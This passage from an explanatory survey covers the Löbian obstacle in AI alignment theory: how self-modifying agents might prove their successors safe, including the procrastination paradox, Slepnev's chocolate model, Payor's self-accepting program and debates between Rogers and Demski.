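The series can go on for ever if the parent relies on its successor for fewer kinds of statement. Fallenstein had earlier found an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. A consistent theory can still prove some falsehoods, but not a false general statement whose cases a computer can check one by one. An example is "for every t, the AI does not destroy the world in the first t time steps", in a world that a computer could simulate. If this were false, it would fail for some particular t, and a calculation of what happens up to then would give a proof of the failure in the successor's theory. If the theory also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent. So a parent that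 can prove its successor's theory consistent can accept any conclusion of this form.

Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total expected reward can take the same form if the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough. For every pair of cut-off times, the parent compares two totals. The default's total includes only its rewards up to one cut-off. The rewrite's total includes its rewards up to the other cut-off, plus the most it could possibly earn afterwards. The rewrite is at least as good as the default if its total is at least as high for every pair.

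Successors still become weaker in this sequence, because no theory in it can prove the previous one consistent. If one could, the previous theory could prove that fact and then prove its own consistency. The parent therefore can't approve an exact copy of itself on these grounds. It also gets no assurance that something will eventually happen, because checking one moment after another could never refute such a claim.

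### Putting a task off for ever

An agent that did rely on its own theory for such claims could put off a task forever, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants to press a button and doesn't care when. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step, with the same program. It reasons that at that step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine because it will press the button later. Since it trusts that whatever it proves is true, it concludes that it will press the button either way, so it can safely wait. The same argument works at every later step, and the agent never presses the button.

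The agent can reason this way if its theory has the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true". By Löb's theorem, any such theory is inconsistent, so we should expect the agent to make bad decisions. But getting around Löb's theorem isn't enough to avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also affects a system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities.

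An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete the argument, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The obstacle that stops it from approving safe successors also stops it from procrastinating. In LaVictoire's chain, a proof that everyone continues would make everyone continue. Here, a proof that the agent will always press the button later would make it wait forever, which would make the proved statement false, so a sound theory can't prove it.

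In their paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to keep the same theory for every generation by using parametric polymorphism, which resembles the player with an unspecified level in Fallenstein's game. The theory refers to a number κ without fixing its value. One of its axioms is that if κ is above zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. A parent can then approve a successor with the same theory, but whenever it relies on the successor's proofs, its conclusion is one step weaker than the one the successor proved.

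Fallenstein and Soares also considered Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves once they prove that the rewrite is an improvement. These face the Löbian obstacle and a second difficulty. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, carrying on might lead it to approve any plan, including the best possible one. It can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better. LaVictoire's agents have a different reason for quitting, which is that an inconsistent theory might make their successors explode.

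### The chocolate model

Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) leaves out utilities. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. As in LaVictoire's model, X has an ideal test of provability in PA.

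A program can win by accepting no successors, or only exact copies of itself. A less restrictive rule is to accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. A program with this rule wins, but it doesn't accept itself. If PA proved that the program was a winner, PA would also prove that the program rejects any program that refuses chocolate. PA would then prove that it never proves such a program is a winner, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

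Slepnev next considered an X that accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This X accepts itself, since the condition is trivial when Y is X. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program. For any Y, let A be the sentence "X accepts Y".

1. Winners accept only winners, so PA proves that A implies "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".
2. Suppose PA proves A. By step 1, PA also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This is X's condition for accepting Y, so A is true.
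3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

X therefore accepts Y even if Y refuses chocolate, which makes X a loser. The sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is then true only because X isn't a winner.

Slepnev's solution is to count the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps then neither can Y.

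We can prove by induction that X wins. X can't lose in one step. Now suppose that it can't lose within n steps. Since PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose within n steps either. X could lose in n + 1 steps only by accepting a successor that loses in n, so X can't lose within n + 1 steps. Therefore, X never loses.

Löb's theorem no longer makes X accept everything. If X accepts Y, it follows only that Y can't lose within n steps if X can't lose within n + 1. This is too weak to meet X's condition, which requires that Y can't lose within n steps whenever X can't lose within n.

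| X accepts Y if PA proves that | Does X accept itself? | Does X win? |
|---|---|---|
| Y is a winner | No | Yes |
| if X is a winner, then Y is a winner | Yes | No |
| for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, neither can Y | Yes | Yes |

Under the last rule, X also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. But PA doesn't prove that X is a winner, for the same reason as under the first rule. X proves only that its successor is no closer to losing than X is. The proof that X wins depends on the soundness of PA, which X doesn't prove.

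A correspondent suggested a rule that doesn't count steps, in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. A program that follows this rule also wins and accepts itself. Slepnev found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and this one rejects, so the two rules aren't equivalent.

### Proving that a safety proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor used the chocolate model to show that a program can accept itself if it looks for a different kind of proof. A program that accepts Y when PA proves that Y is a winner cannot accept itself, because it would have to prove "if PA proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner" for every Y. Payor's program has to prove only that a proof about each successor will exist when it is needed.

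A program is certified if it says yes to chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, PA proves that Y is certified. This definition is circular, but it refers to itself only inside a claim about provability, so Gödel's methods can be used to construct it, just as they are used to construct the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. Payor's program says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is certified.

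To be certified, this program must accept chocolate, which it does, and it must accept Y only if PA proves that Y is certified. The program accepts Y only if PA proves that Y is certified, so the second requirement becomes "if PA proves that Y is certified, then PA proves that Y is certified". PA proves this trivially, so the program accepts itself.

The program is also a winner, given that PA is sound. If it accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is certified, so Y is certified and says yes to chocolate. The same argument applies to any successor that Y accepts, and so on down the chain. As in Slepnev's model, the program doesn't prove this about itself.

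The program accepts more than its own copies. Payor sketches a proof, using Löb's theorem, that it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts the older program that looks for such proofs. A commenter worried that the circular definition might have many solutions, in which case the program would accept only successors that used the same solution. The commenter then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

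However, the program rejects a successor that accepts Y when PA proves that PA proves that Y is certified. If PA is sound, this successor is just as safe, since whatever PA proves to be provable is provable. But PA can't prove that in general. Payor concludes that the program still can't trust its own theory, and calls the method brittle and specific to the problem. The method works because the successor would search for the right kind of proof anyway.

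Payor notes that a commenter called Giles had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier. Payor thinks the Löbian difficulties arise because current formal systems don't properly account for self-knowledge. Payor's website mentions work on models of proof to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proofs with probabilities. In its framework, an agent trusts another agent (which may be its own later self) if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent given the chance. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect that changing its successor won't lead to anything better, and doesn't need a proof that the successor is safe. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but hadn't shown that probabilistic agents would trust their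 successors.

Demski and colleagues prove such results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If only the agent's outward behaviour matters, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have planned the same behaviour without the modification. But this agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later one. Real agents can't do this, and assuming they can rules out Vingean reflection.

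UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which can lead to coordination problems. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one. An agent like this has a reason to modify itself, so the result for UDT 1.0 has to assume such problems don't arise.

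The main proof considers a modification that forces the agent's later self to make a particular choice. Demski and colleagues assume that forcing a choice is worth no more than letting the later self make the same choice freely. The agent knows that its later self will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, even though it doesn't know which action that is. If the agent expects that choice to be at least as good as any it could force, it has no reason to interfere.

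This last condition is the hardest to justify. The agent must know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it almost violates the requirement that the choice be unpredictable. They also restrict each modification to a single later choice. The agents must form expectations about their own expectations, which Demski and colleagues suggest handling with the framework of Christiano and colleagues. The procrastination paradox reappeared in that framework, so a better version of the theorem would also have to deal with the paradox.

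A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make mistakes about the value of its later choices. If it underestimates them by at most ε, then by its own estimate it can gain at most ε from a modification. The follow-up also argues that, under further conditions, the average error of an agent that learns from experience will tend to zero. But this can happen even if the agent occasionally makes large errors, and a single error could lead it to make a bad modification that it can't reverse. Demski and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

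### Confidence without proof

Slepnev's and Payor's programs are safe only if PA is sound, but neither program proves that it is. Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that agents don't need to prove the soundness of their logic. Any agent that acts on its own conclusions already takes them to be true. Rogers gives the example of a chess program whose rules omit castling. It may follow its rules perfectly and still draw false conclusions about the game, and no proof from those rules could show that they are correct. The agent has to begin with some confidence in its logic, test that logic against experience and revise it if it fails. According to Rogers, agents should extend the same confidence to each other's proofs, which would remove the obstacle.

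Rogers accepts that an agent can't add this confidence to its logic as an axiom about that logic, because the logic would become inconsistent. The agent has to hold it outside the logic, as a belief about how the logic relates to the world.

Abram Demski replied that this merely produces a new system. If an agent reasons in a logic L and is also confident that L is sound, it can trust agents that use only L. It can't trust agents that share its confidence in L, including itself, because it has no such confidence in the combination of L and the belief that L is sound. This is the same descending chain as before, where an agent using T₁ can rely on one using T₀ but not on another using T₁.

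Rogers answered that the other agent's confidence doesn't matter as long as it supplies valid proofs in L. This is true of finished proofs, which the parent can check and use as its own. But the parent must decide whether to switch on the successor before the successor has proved anything, so the obstacle concerns proofs the parent hasn't seen. If the parent acts only on proofs in L, Löb's theorem still prevents it from relying on those future proofs. If the parent can also act on its confidence in L while the successor can't, the successor is weaker than the parent.

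*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting a second agent think but not act. It would look for proofs, and the first agent would decide what to do with them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. The drawback is that the first agent must stay in charge of every action, so it never hands over control to a more capable successor.

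Rogers and Demski also disagreed about what trust means. Rogers thought that any definition on which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty, while Demski wanted to know whether an agent would rely on another for important tasks. Demski later admitted insisting too stubbornly on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. But Demski had also asked for an agent design that would use unproved confidence to decide when to delegate. Rogers offered none, arguing that there was no problem to solve.
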